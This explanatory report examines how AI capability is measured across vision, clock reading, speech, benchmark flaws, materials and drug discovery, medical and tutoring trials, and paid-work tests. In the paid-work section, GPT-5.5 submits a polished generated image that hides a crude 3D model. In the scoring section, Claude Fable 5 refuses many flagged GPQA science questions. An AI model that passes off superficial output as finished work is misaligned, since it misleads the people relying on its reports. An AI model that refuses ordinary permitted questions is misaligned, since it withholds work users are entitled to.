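Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of them the model had misread something visible, such as which way a person was facing. In 41% it had missed something the scene only implied, and in 5% it had reasoned badly from facts it had right. Models did better when they could write code to crop and enlarge the pictures. Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 41.2% to 57.7% on a subset of the questions. But the tools did not help with depth. Without tools, models mistook overlap in the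 picture for alignment in space 102 times, and with tools they did so 101 times.

Some video scores go out of date unnoticed. Stanford HAI reported that no model had reached the human score of 74.4% on Video-MMMU, a set of questions about educational videos. The best entry on the benchmark's leaderboard was a small model, which scored 66%. Wizwand's *Visual Question Answering on Video-MMMU 1.0 (sampled examples)* lists 86% for Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, though only on a sample of the questions.

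Programs that generate video may also be useful for understanding it. Google DeepMind researchers tried their video generator Veo 3 on 62 kinds of visual task that it hadn't been trained for, including tracing the edges of objects and solving mazes. It managed some of them, although specialised systems were still better at most individual tasks. Language models similarly gained many abilities from training on a single task.

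### Why clocks are hard

The AI Index used reading analogue clocks as its example of a jagged profile, in which a system is expert at some tasks but poor at others that people find no harder. Models had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, but the best model read clocks correctly about half the time.

When the ClockBench test came out in September 2025, the best of 11 models read 13.3% of 180 clock faces correctly. By March 2026 the best score was 50.6% (50.1% in the AI Index's summary). The latest figure, from the leaderboard in September 2026, is 66.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*), compared with 90.7% for people.

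People and models also make different kinds of errors. When the benchmark launched, the typical error on a misread clock was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. One cause may be that the hour hand is too short to reach the numbers. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touches the label, but much less well when they have to extend its line to the label.

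In a 2025 study described by Stanford HAI, models given extra training on 5,000 computer-drawn clocks improved on familiar styles but still failed on photographs of real clocks and on dials with unusual shapes or thinner hands. Progress on ClockBench is more convincing because its full set of questions is private, as The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* notes. But developers can still make any number of practice clocks, so the improvement may not carry over to other tasks that involve judging angles.

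Image generators also have trouble with clocks. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 of them to draw three clocks. When he did not specify a time, all three showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures, because watch advertisements nearly always show that time. When he gave the times in digits, the 20 current models got all three clocks right in only 34% of pictures. Adding a drawing of a correct dial raised this to 75%.

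Clocks are an extreme case, but models have similar weaknesses on other visual tasks. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many picture problems that the top models of 2025 had failed, but it put their geometric reasoning at the level of young children's.

### Speech and other sounds

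The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate:

error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*N* is the number of words the speaker said, and the other letters are the numbers of words the system substituted, dropped and inserted. If the speaker says "the ship sailed into the harbour" and the system writes "the ship sailed into harbour", it has dropped one word in six, an error rate of 17%.

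Even small general-purpose models can now transcribe speech fairly well. *Gemma 4*, a summary of the documentation for Google's open-weight models, lists an error rate of 0.08, or about 8 errors per 100 words, for the small E4B version on FLEURS, a multilingual speech recognition test. The same model scored 35.5 on CoVoST, which tests the translation of speech in one language into text in another. Larger and specialised systems may do considerably better.

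Recognising sounds other than speech, such as a siren or a failing engine, is a separate task that broad surveys of AI often leave out. The AI Index's chapter on technical performance has sections on language, images and video but none on hearing. Bean's review excluded benchmarks that required audio, and Guo's team removed the soundtracks from their videos. There is much less evidence that AI matches people at hearing than at reading.

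### What can make a score misleading

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. OpenAI was concerned that models might have read about the flaws used in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. A perfect score on the original test was therefore a poor guide to performance on new flaws, though contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the new flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

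A saturated test, on which models score close to the maximum, hides real differences between them. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions on which human experts scored 81.2%. Six models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, with GPT-6 Astra 1.4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test, the gap between the same two models was 42 points.

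Wrong answers in the answer key also distort scores, especially near the top of the scale. If 5% of the key is wrong, a system that answers everything correctly will score only about 95%, and a system that scores 100% has probably seen the key. Stanford HAI reports that researchers found invalid questions at rates from 2% on a mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 42% probably covers only the 50 GSM8K questions that a detection method rated most suspicious, since that is what the chart's label, "Precision@50", normally means. The rate among the rest could be far lower.

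Developers can also raise a score by changing how they run the model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public puzzle games with the official set-up, and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products. One of these settings lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. Using a common set-up makes comparisons between models fairer, but the higher score is closer to the performance customers would get.

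Scoring rules can matter just as much. Claude Fable 5 refused many science questions that its safety system flagged as dangerous, and the tester Vals AI let another Claude model answer those. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond under this rule and came second. With refusals counted as failures, the same model scored 55.56% and came 94th.

Benchmark comparisons can understate human ability. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, human experts scored 53.7% and the best model in the original study scored 57.7%. But the experts had only 15 minutes per question, and some of the documents would take far longer to read. Experts with more time might have matched or beaten the model. Bean's team found that only 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed included any human comparison.

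### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability people say it measures. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but was responding to unintended cues from the people watching. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the horse as a warning about AI tests in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). A language model may likewise reach the right answer in a way that has little to do with the ability being tested.

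One way to test for general ability is to change a task in a way that should not matter. In PlanBench, a model must produce complete plans, such as the order in which to move blocks to build certain stacks. On the standard version, GPT-5 solved 205 tasks across eight kinds of problem, and LAMA, a specialised planning program, solved 204. Researchers then scrambled the descriptions to disguise what the problems were about, while keeping the logic the same. LAMA still solved 204, but GPT-5 dropped to 152, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 dropped from 157 to 93.

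GPT-5 had seemed to plan as well as LAMA, but some of its score must have depended on familiar words. With meaningless names, it still solved most of the tasks it had solved before, so it was doing more than matching words. People would probably find planning harder with such names too. Both language models date from 2025, so newer ones may be less affected.

Researchers can also compare a benchmark with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities. If scores on a "reasoning" test correlate just as strongly with scores on a vocabulary test, the first test is probably measuring something broader than reasoning, or something different.

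Few benchmark designers have carefully checked whether their tests measure what they are meant to. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and nearly every paper had some weakness. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Of the papers that defined the ability they were testing, nearly half used a contested definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, since reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately well, and the review left out tests that companies published on their own.

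Their worked example is GSM8K. They judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but thought its designers should have explained how success on such problems relates to logical reasoning more broadly. Models also did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same type, probably because the originals had leaked into training data.

Another problem with exams written for people is that they leave out abilities that examiners can take for granted in a person but not in a model. A person who can answer graduate-level physics questions can almost certainly read a clock and tell whether a car will fit into a parking space. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, well above the human experts, but 53.6% on questions that ordinary adults answer at a glance.

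## Cells, materials and drugs: laboratory tests and re-analyses

Only laboratory work can show whether a predicted crystal exists or a new drug works, and it is much slower than checking a formal proof, which a computer can do in minutes. Making one compound can take weeks, and testing a drug takes years. AI systems, most of them specialised, now propose candidates far faster than anyone can test them. Announcements have often gone beyond what experiments had shown, and some claims have looked weaker after other researchers re-analysed the data.

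### Why a predicted crystal may not form

A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms. To predict whether a new one can exist, researchers calculate its energy, usually with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum equations for electrons. They then compare it with the best alternative use of the same atoms:

Δ = *E*(crystal) − *E*(best mixture of other compounds)

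If Δ is negative, the atoms cannot lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds, and databases list the crystal as stable.

In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) put the typical error of these calculated energies at tens of millielectronvolts per atom, about the same size as the margin for most compounds. The standard calculation also assumes a temperature of absolute zero and a perfectly regular pattern of atoms. In a hot furnace, two similar elements may instead mix at random over the same positions, which chemists call disorder. Δ also depends on which alternatives are included, so a compound can look stable because nobody has yet calculated the energy of a more stable alternative. Pires and colleagues write of materials science that "there is no proof assistant here" like Lean, which mathematicians can use to check a doubtful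 step.

A material can be hard to identify even after chemists have made a sample. They usually shine X-rays on the powder and compare the pattern of peaks with the one they expect. X-rays scatter off electrons, and an iron atom has only one electron fewer than a cobalt atom, so the two are hard to tell apart this way. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, calculated that in two of their compounds, the extra peaks from a regular arrangement of iron and cobalt would be at most 0.04% as strong as the main peak. They could not tell whether they had made the predicted crystal or its disordered version.

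### GNoME and the A-Lab

The best-known dispute began with two papers in November 2023. One described GNoME, a specialised DeepMind system in which a neural network estimates the energies of candidate crystals and density functional theory (DFT) calculations check the promising ones. According to slides by DeepMind's Aykol (2024), GNoME found 2.2 million structures that appeared stable when compared with those in the Materials Project, a public database. Far fewer remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another. Google DeepMind (2023) offered 380,000 of them to the database and reported that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the new structures.

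Those 736 are good evidence that some of the predictions were right. They are little help in estimating the success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. GNoME also didn't lead to these discoveries, since the laboratories had worked independently. According to Aykol's slides, GNoME's stability predictions did help Miura and colleagues make a set of new four-element chlorides.

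In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri looked for compounds on the list that were novel, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any. 404 Media reports that nothing in their random sample met all three conditions, although they expected the full list to contain some strikingly novel compounds. They also objected to the word "material", which they would reserve for something with a demonstrated use. DeepMind responded that it stood by "all claims" in its paper, according to Silicon Republic.

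The two sides were partly arguing about different things. GNoME predicts whether a compound is stable, and a stable compound with no known use does not refute its predictions. But DeepMind had presented the list as a major advance in materials discovery, and for that purpose a chemist needs to know which of the 380,000 entries are worth a month's work.

The other paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Software proposed a recipe for each target compound, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software used the X-ray pattern to identify what had formed. If the yield was poor, the system tried another recipe. The paper reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

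Josh Leeman and colleagues, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-analysed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues' summary of that analysis, about two thirds were probably known compounds in which elements shared positions at random, and chemists had already reported most of the rest. Other groups reached similar conclusions.

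Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team replied in a 2026 *Author Correction* that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They dropped one compound that the training data had included by mistake, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. After re-analysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they upheld 36 of the 40 and marked four as inconclusive. They also replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the original paper's title.

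So the success rate fell only from 71% to 63%, but the claim of discovery mostly no longer held. The 36 also include partly disordered versions of the targets, which Di Gianluca's team would count as different compounds. The A-Lab did show that robots can plan and run a synthesis campaign with little help, and its later work makes better use of that ability. *The Precursor Genome* presents 1,035 reactions between pairs of starting materials that the laboratory ran autonomously, with the full conditions for each. Published recipes rarely record conditions so completely.

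### An experiment with 34 predicted compounds

Di Gianluca and colleagues tested how often database predictions are correct. They chose 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc, heated some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and examined the results with X-rays.

| What formed | Number of targets |
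|---|---|
| A predicted structure | 6 |
| A different regular structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered solid | 1 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Three of the eight compounds in the first two rows were already in the older literature, but the team discovered this only in a later, more thorough search. Critics had found the same mistake in the A-Lab paper, which shows how easy it is to make. By its strictest standard, the team had three new compounds: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Each made up more than 90% of its sample by weight.

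These three are a laboratory success of 2026, but only partly a success for AI, because the predictions came from physics calculations. Claude helped to write the analysis code and search the literature. The later use of specialised neural networks was more interesting. One estimates from a compound's formula how likely its elements are to mix at random, and another tests whether a crystal would hold together when its atoms vibrate. Eleven targets had a low risk of disorder, passed the vibration test and lay below the stability line in one of the databases. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 targets did.

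Eight out of 11 is probably too high, because the team chose the criteria after seeing the results and some of the compounds were already known. A new set of targets would give a fairer test. Still, the two networks appear to supply information that the databases lack. The databases also often conflict. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

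Success rates elsewhere have varied widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues recall that one team made 15 of 16 compounds it had predicted within a single well-understood chemical family, while another tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. Reporting only results like the first would give a very misleading picture of the method.

### Switching genes on and off

Biologists can now switch a chosen gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are far too many combinations of genes to test them all, so a program that could predict the results would be valuable. Several groups have built foundation models for this purpose. These are large networks trained on measurements from millions of single cells, much as language models are trained on text, and researchers can then adapt them to particular tasks.

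Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other neural networks. Their main dataset came from cancer cells in which experimenters had switched on 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and had to predict the effects of the other half. The team repeated this with five random splits.

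The rival method needs no neural network. It assumes that the effects of two genes simply add up:

*ŷ* = *y*_A + *y*_B − *y*₀

Here *y*₀ is another gene's normal activity on a logarithmic scale, and *y*_A and *y*_B are its activity after switching on gene A or gene B alone. If the normal value is 3, and gene A alone raises it to 5 and gene B alone raises it to 4, the prediction for both together is 5 + 4 − 3 = 6. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this sum.

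The sum cannot predict surprises, where two genes together have an effect that one wouldn't expect from either alone. Biologists would most want a model for these cases. The data contained 5,035 surprises out of a possible 124,000, but the networks were no better at finding them than a rule that assumes the cell never changes. For most genes, three of the foundation models made the same predictions whichever genes the experimenters had switched on.

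The networks also had to predict the effect of single genes that were absent from their training data. None consistently beat simply predicting the average effect seen in training. A simple linear model trained on similar experiments in another type of cell did best. Training on measurements from millions of undisturbed cells helped much less. Data on interventions evidently mattered more than model size or the amount of general data.

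The comparison looks fair. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review the code, and when one group's correction made its model perform worse, they kept the better result. But they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and three of the foundation models were not designed for this task.

Later comparisons mostly agree. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as the established methods on ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), from the drug company Pfizer, also found that a simple method beat the best networks. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result for a related task, predicting how an unfamiliar group of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

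The choice of score may explain part of this. As with weather, scores based on squared errors favour cautious predictions, so a model could score badly and still be good at picking out the few genes that change most. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result with several other scores, but a review of the field, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, points to newer benchmarks with measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". Developers have meanwhile released more ambitious "virtual cell" models, including Evo 2 and STATE, but Stanford HAI notes that their predictions still need to be confirmed by laboratory experiments.

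### Weak baselines, leaked data and missing failures

The developers of these gene models had published comparisons in which their models performed best. One of the models, scGPT, had outperformed a linear model, but according to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model appears to have been set up so that it predicted no change for any unfamiliar gene. Such a model is a weak baseline, meaning a comparison model that is easy to beat because it was badly chosen or badly set up.

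Weak baselines are common in research that compares neural networks with standard programs for solving the equations of fluid flow. A network that gives a rough answer quickly may look a thousand times faster than a standard program running at much higher accuracy. It should be compared with the standard program at the same accuracy, which may be just as fast. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, examined 76 articles that claimed to beat standard methods. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some of those networks may still be useful, but the articles do not establish that they are.

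Another fault, data leakage, occurs when a system gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. The simplest kind is benchmark contamination. In a subtler kind, a program "predicts" high blood pressure from a list of a patient's medicines that includes pills for high blood pressure.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They collected only cases that someone had already noticed, so the number is not an error rate, and the true total is probably higher. They also re-analysed studies that predicted civil wars. After they removed the leaks, complex models did not do meaningfully better than a statistical method that political scientists had used for decades.

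A problem similar to leakage occurs in materials research, where a compound presented as a discovery may already be in the system's training data. The showcase example for Microsoft's MatterGen, a program that generates crystal structures, was a tantalum–chromium oxide. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that this compound was in MatterGen's training data. Chemists first made a disordered form of it in 1971.

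A third problem is that failures often go unpublished. McGreivy and Hakim found signs that fluids researchers tend to report only the comparisons they win. Readers can't correct for this from a single paper, even a careful one. Di Gianluca's list of 34 attempts is more informative than a paper on the three new compounds alone would have been, because it includes the 26 that did not form.

### Rentosertib, a drug designed with AI

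Drugs face the strictest laboratory test, because regulators require trials in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. Rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, is the most advanced drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs with a median survival of three to four years. One of the company's specialised systems identified the protein TNIK as a likely driver of the scarring, and others generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the search for a target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2025) gives 2.5 to 4 years as typical for this stage.

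After a safety trial in 78 healthy people, 71 patients in China took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* that 72–83% of patients on the drug and 71% of those on the placebo had at least one side effect. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the main reasons for stopping treatment. The trial's primary aim was to test safety, and it met that aim.

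The result that drew attention was for lung capacity, the amount of air a patient can forcibly breathe out. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.9 to 185.9 ml. In the 17 on the placebo, it fell by 20.3 ml, with an interval from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6. The drug's advantage is the difference between the two averages, and a rough margin of error for it comes from combining the half-widths of the two intervals:

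118.7 ± √(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 119 ± 130 ml

By this rough calculation, the data are compatible with a large benefit and, just barely, with no benefit. The measurements were also noisy. One patient on the placebo had two readings before treatment that differed by more than 600 ml. An error of that size in one patient would move the average of a group of 17 by 35 ml. Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, said that the groups were small and that larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

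Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose in a larger, phase III trial, the stage at which a company tries to prove that a drug works. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reports that 320 patients at 47 centres in China will receive the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and that the main measure is yearly loss of lung capacity. Full results cannot arrive before late 2027.

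McTiernan thinks the earlier trial already settled whether AI can identify a target and design a molecule. It settled the second part, since the molecule reached patients and was safe enough to continue. It is still unknown whether TNIK was the right target, which depends on whether blocking it helps people. Even a clear success would be only one drug. Learning whether AI makes drugs more likely to work would require following all the candidates that companies found with AI, including the ones they quietly dropped, and comparing them with candidates found without AI.

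### General-purpose models in the laboratory

None of the systems in these three cases could do the others' tasks. GNoME cannot model genes, and the gene models cannot design drugs. Any single system that works across laboratory science will more likely be a general-purpose model that operates specialised tools, as Claude did in protein design.

Pires and colleagues tried this arrangement in materials science. They connected Claude Opus 5.5 to their database of crystals, their specialised neural networks and a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions, and asked it to find a cheap, non-toxic material that nobody had tried in a solar cell. The agent made 45 calls to these tools in a little over four minutes. It rejected its first choice, a strontium tin sulfide, because the best reaction to make it released so little energy that the metals would probably mix at random. It settled on a compound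 of strontium, zinc and phosphorus that chemists had made only once, in 2011. One of the specialised networks predicted how the compound would absorb light, and a later physics calculation agreed within the expected error.

The rejection is the most impressive step because the agent predicted the disorder that had spoiled so many earlier predictions. With only web search, the same agent proposed materials already discussed in the literature. Its broad knowledge was useful mainly when combined with years of specialised calculations. Each answer came from a single run, and the agent produced a plan for an experiment. Stanford HAI said that, across science, the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment "remains short", partly because scientists can test only a fraction of what AI proposes.

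## Medicine, teaching, paid work, driving and robots: trials and field records

An exam question usually contains everything a system needs to answer it, but a patient may forget to mention a symptom, and a student may never open the tutoring program. Researchers find out how well AI works in these conditions by running trials with real users or examining the records of systems already in use.

In a randomised trial, researchers use a lottery to decide who gets the AI. The two groups then differ only by chance in everything else, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI. Trials in schools usually report the effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores vary:

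effect = (average score with AI − average score without AI) / standard deviation of scores

An effect of 0.25 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Researchers normally count everyone who was offered the AI, including people who ignored it, so the result is the effect of offering the AI. This may be much smaller than its effect on people who use it.

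Field records cover far more ordinary use than a trial can, including rare events such as serious car crashes. But the AI use they cover isn't randomly assigned, so researchers have to construct a fair comparison afterwards.

### A clinical trial in Kenya

Language models were good at diagnosing written cases before many clinics had tried them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, reports a 2024 trial with 50 doctors in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on such cases by itself. Doctors who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference materials scored 76%, little better than the 74% scored with those materials alone.

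*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a much larger trial of whether a language model helps patients. The trial ran in 16 Kenyan clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, the health workers who saw the patients. About half used an electronic records system with a language model built in, and the others used the same system without it. The officers remained responsible for every decision, and patients did not see the tool.

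The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Among 9,691 patients, the rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, according to the medical news site ReachMD. If the two groups were about equal in size, a rough 95% margin of error for the difference is:

0.2 ± 1.96 × √(2.2 × 97.8 / 4,845 + 2.0 × 98.0 / 4,845) ≈ 0.2 ± 0.6 percentage points

The true margin of error is probably wider, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. The trial found no benefit to patients, but it could easily have missed one large enough to prevent a fifth of the failures.

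University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the officers made better clinical decisions and wrote better notes with the AI. Most patients in these clinics did well within two weeks with or without AI, so better decisions could do little to change the main outcome. They might matter more for patients with serious or long-lasting illnesses, but it would take another trial to establish that.

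Randomised trials of language models in medicine are still scarce. The review *Clinical trials on AI language model use in digestive healthcare* (KeAi, 2026) found only 14 worldwide, four of which had published results. Reports of high scores on written cases are much more common than evidence about patients.

### Three AI tutors with different results

Three trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, seem to contradict one another. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* found a substantial gain in mathematics in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* found a small gain in Tennessee schools that used Khanmigo, the tutor of the learning website Khan Academy. Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* found lower grades at the University of Maryland. All three tutors ran on general-purpose language models.

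| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 48 school classes | Low-scoring pupils in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Where students met the tutor | In lessons that the teacher planned around it | One click away during daily maths practice | In an optional chatbot on the course website |
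| Use | 69% reached 12 hours | The median student sent messages on a third of practice days | About 15% tried it at least once |
| Outcome | Test by an outside company | District's standard test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.29 to −0.37 SD |

The Sierra Leone teachers were mostly responsible for getting students to use the tutor, Gemini. They introduced each topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. Students rarely asked Gemini for just the answer, and it rarely gave it.

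The result reflects this whole arrangement, since the other classes had neither the tablets nor the new kind of lesson. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so training does not explain the difference, but the trial cannot separate the effect of Gemini from the effect of the pair work. Google was testing its own product, although the outside company scored the tests without knowing which students had used it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be very small.

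Google and Fab AI equate the gain to 1.2–1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. Students in these countries often progress slowly, so a moderate gain converts into a large number of years, even though the eight weeks of lessons did not cover a year's syllabus. Stronger students gained much more. The effect was 0.195 SD larger for each standard deviation higher a student started, which implies a gain of only about 0.06 SD for a student who started one standard deviation below average.

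In Tennessee, Khanmigo was available in sessions that pupils had to attend, but most pupils made little use of it. They messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

Oreopoulos and Low found the gains similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so the pupils probably improved because they practised more. Many pupils in the comparison group used other maths software, which made a gain harder to show than in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that most students don't use Khanmigo in a way that realises its potential as a tutor.

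The Maryland result looks the most alarming but is the hardest to believe. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that very few students used the chatbot. If the whole effect of −0.29 SD came from the 15% who did, the average loss for each of them would be:

0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

A drop of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to near the bottom, yet about 40% of the users had opened the chatbot for only one session. The tool may have affected other students indirectly, for example if instructors changed their teaching because they expected students to rely on it. The drop could also be due to chance, because there were only 15 instructors in each group and they set the grades themselves, so a few strict markers could have made a large difference.

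The Maryland trial also tested very little tutoring. Most instructors left the chatbot in a mode that gives answers directly, and only two had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the semester. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their result applies to tutors that guide students more.

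Experiments in which students work with a tutor give better results. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor before a test based on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes tools that instructors built for their own courses, such as a practice tutor that withholds the final answer and a quiz that makes students explain their reasoning before moving on.

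Teachers' control over the work may also explain why an Arizona maths program called Goblins reached more pupils than such software usually does. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) reports that about half of 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week on it, and that they scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less. Pupils were not randomly assigned, so those who used it more may simply have been keener on maths.

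The models can evidently tutor a willing student. The studies in Sierra Leone and Tennessee differed mainly in whether a teacher had built the lesson around the AI tutor, and no benchmark score would have predicted how much that mattered.

### Two measures of paid work

For paid work, researchers can have AI do a task without a human user and compare the result with a professional's work on the same task. The two best-known tests of this kind, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, have given very different impressions of how much work AI can do.

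GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work, and a typical task is to produce a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals compare the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. In the original study, they rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in just under half of the comparisons.

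The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of jobs that freelancers had already done for pay. According to Epoch AI, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours. Scale AI reports a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project. In one project, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. In another, the AI agent has to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, using a recorded voiceover. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

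*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the top score has a margin of error of about 6 points, well below its 20-point lead. Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better working conditions. In the Fable 5 test, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

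The latest GDPval figures are ratings from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the test and compares models with each other. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1,853, which was 130 points more than Fable 5. By the usual rating formula, judges would prefer the newer model's work about 68% of the time. An employer cannot tell from the rating how often that work would match a professional's.

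In autumn 2025, the best models matched experts on nearly half of GDPval's tasks but only 2.5% of freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer, so project length does not explain the gap. The models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, but finished some long coding and digital art jobs in minutes.

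The kind of work is a better explanation. GDPval consists largely of documents, which language models are good at producing. Many freelance projects require an agent to operate graphical software and judge how the result looks, sounds or moves. Models are weak at this, just as they are at telling where things are in a picture.

Graders can also miss failures. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. Judges could notice this only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched people's overall verdict on older models. But it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so automated judging may be adequate for comparing models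 but not for estimating how much work they can do.

### Driverless cars and robots

Driverless cars have the longest field record of any AI system that acts in the physical world. They are specialised systems, and researchers usually compare them with human drivers by the number of crashes per mile:

reduction = 1 − (driverless crashes per million miles) / (human crashes per million miles)

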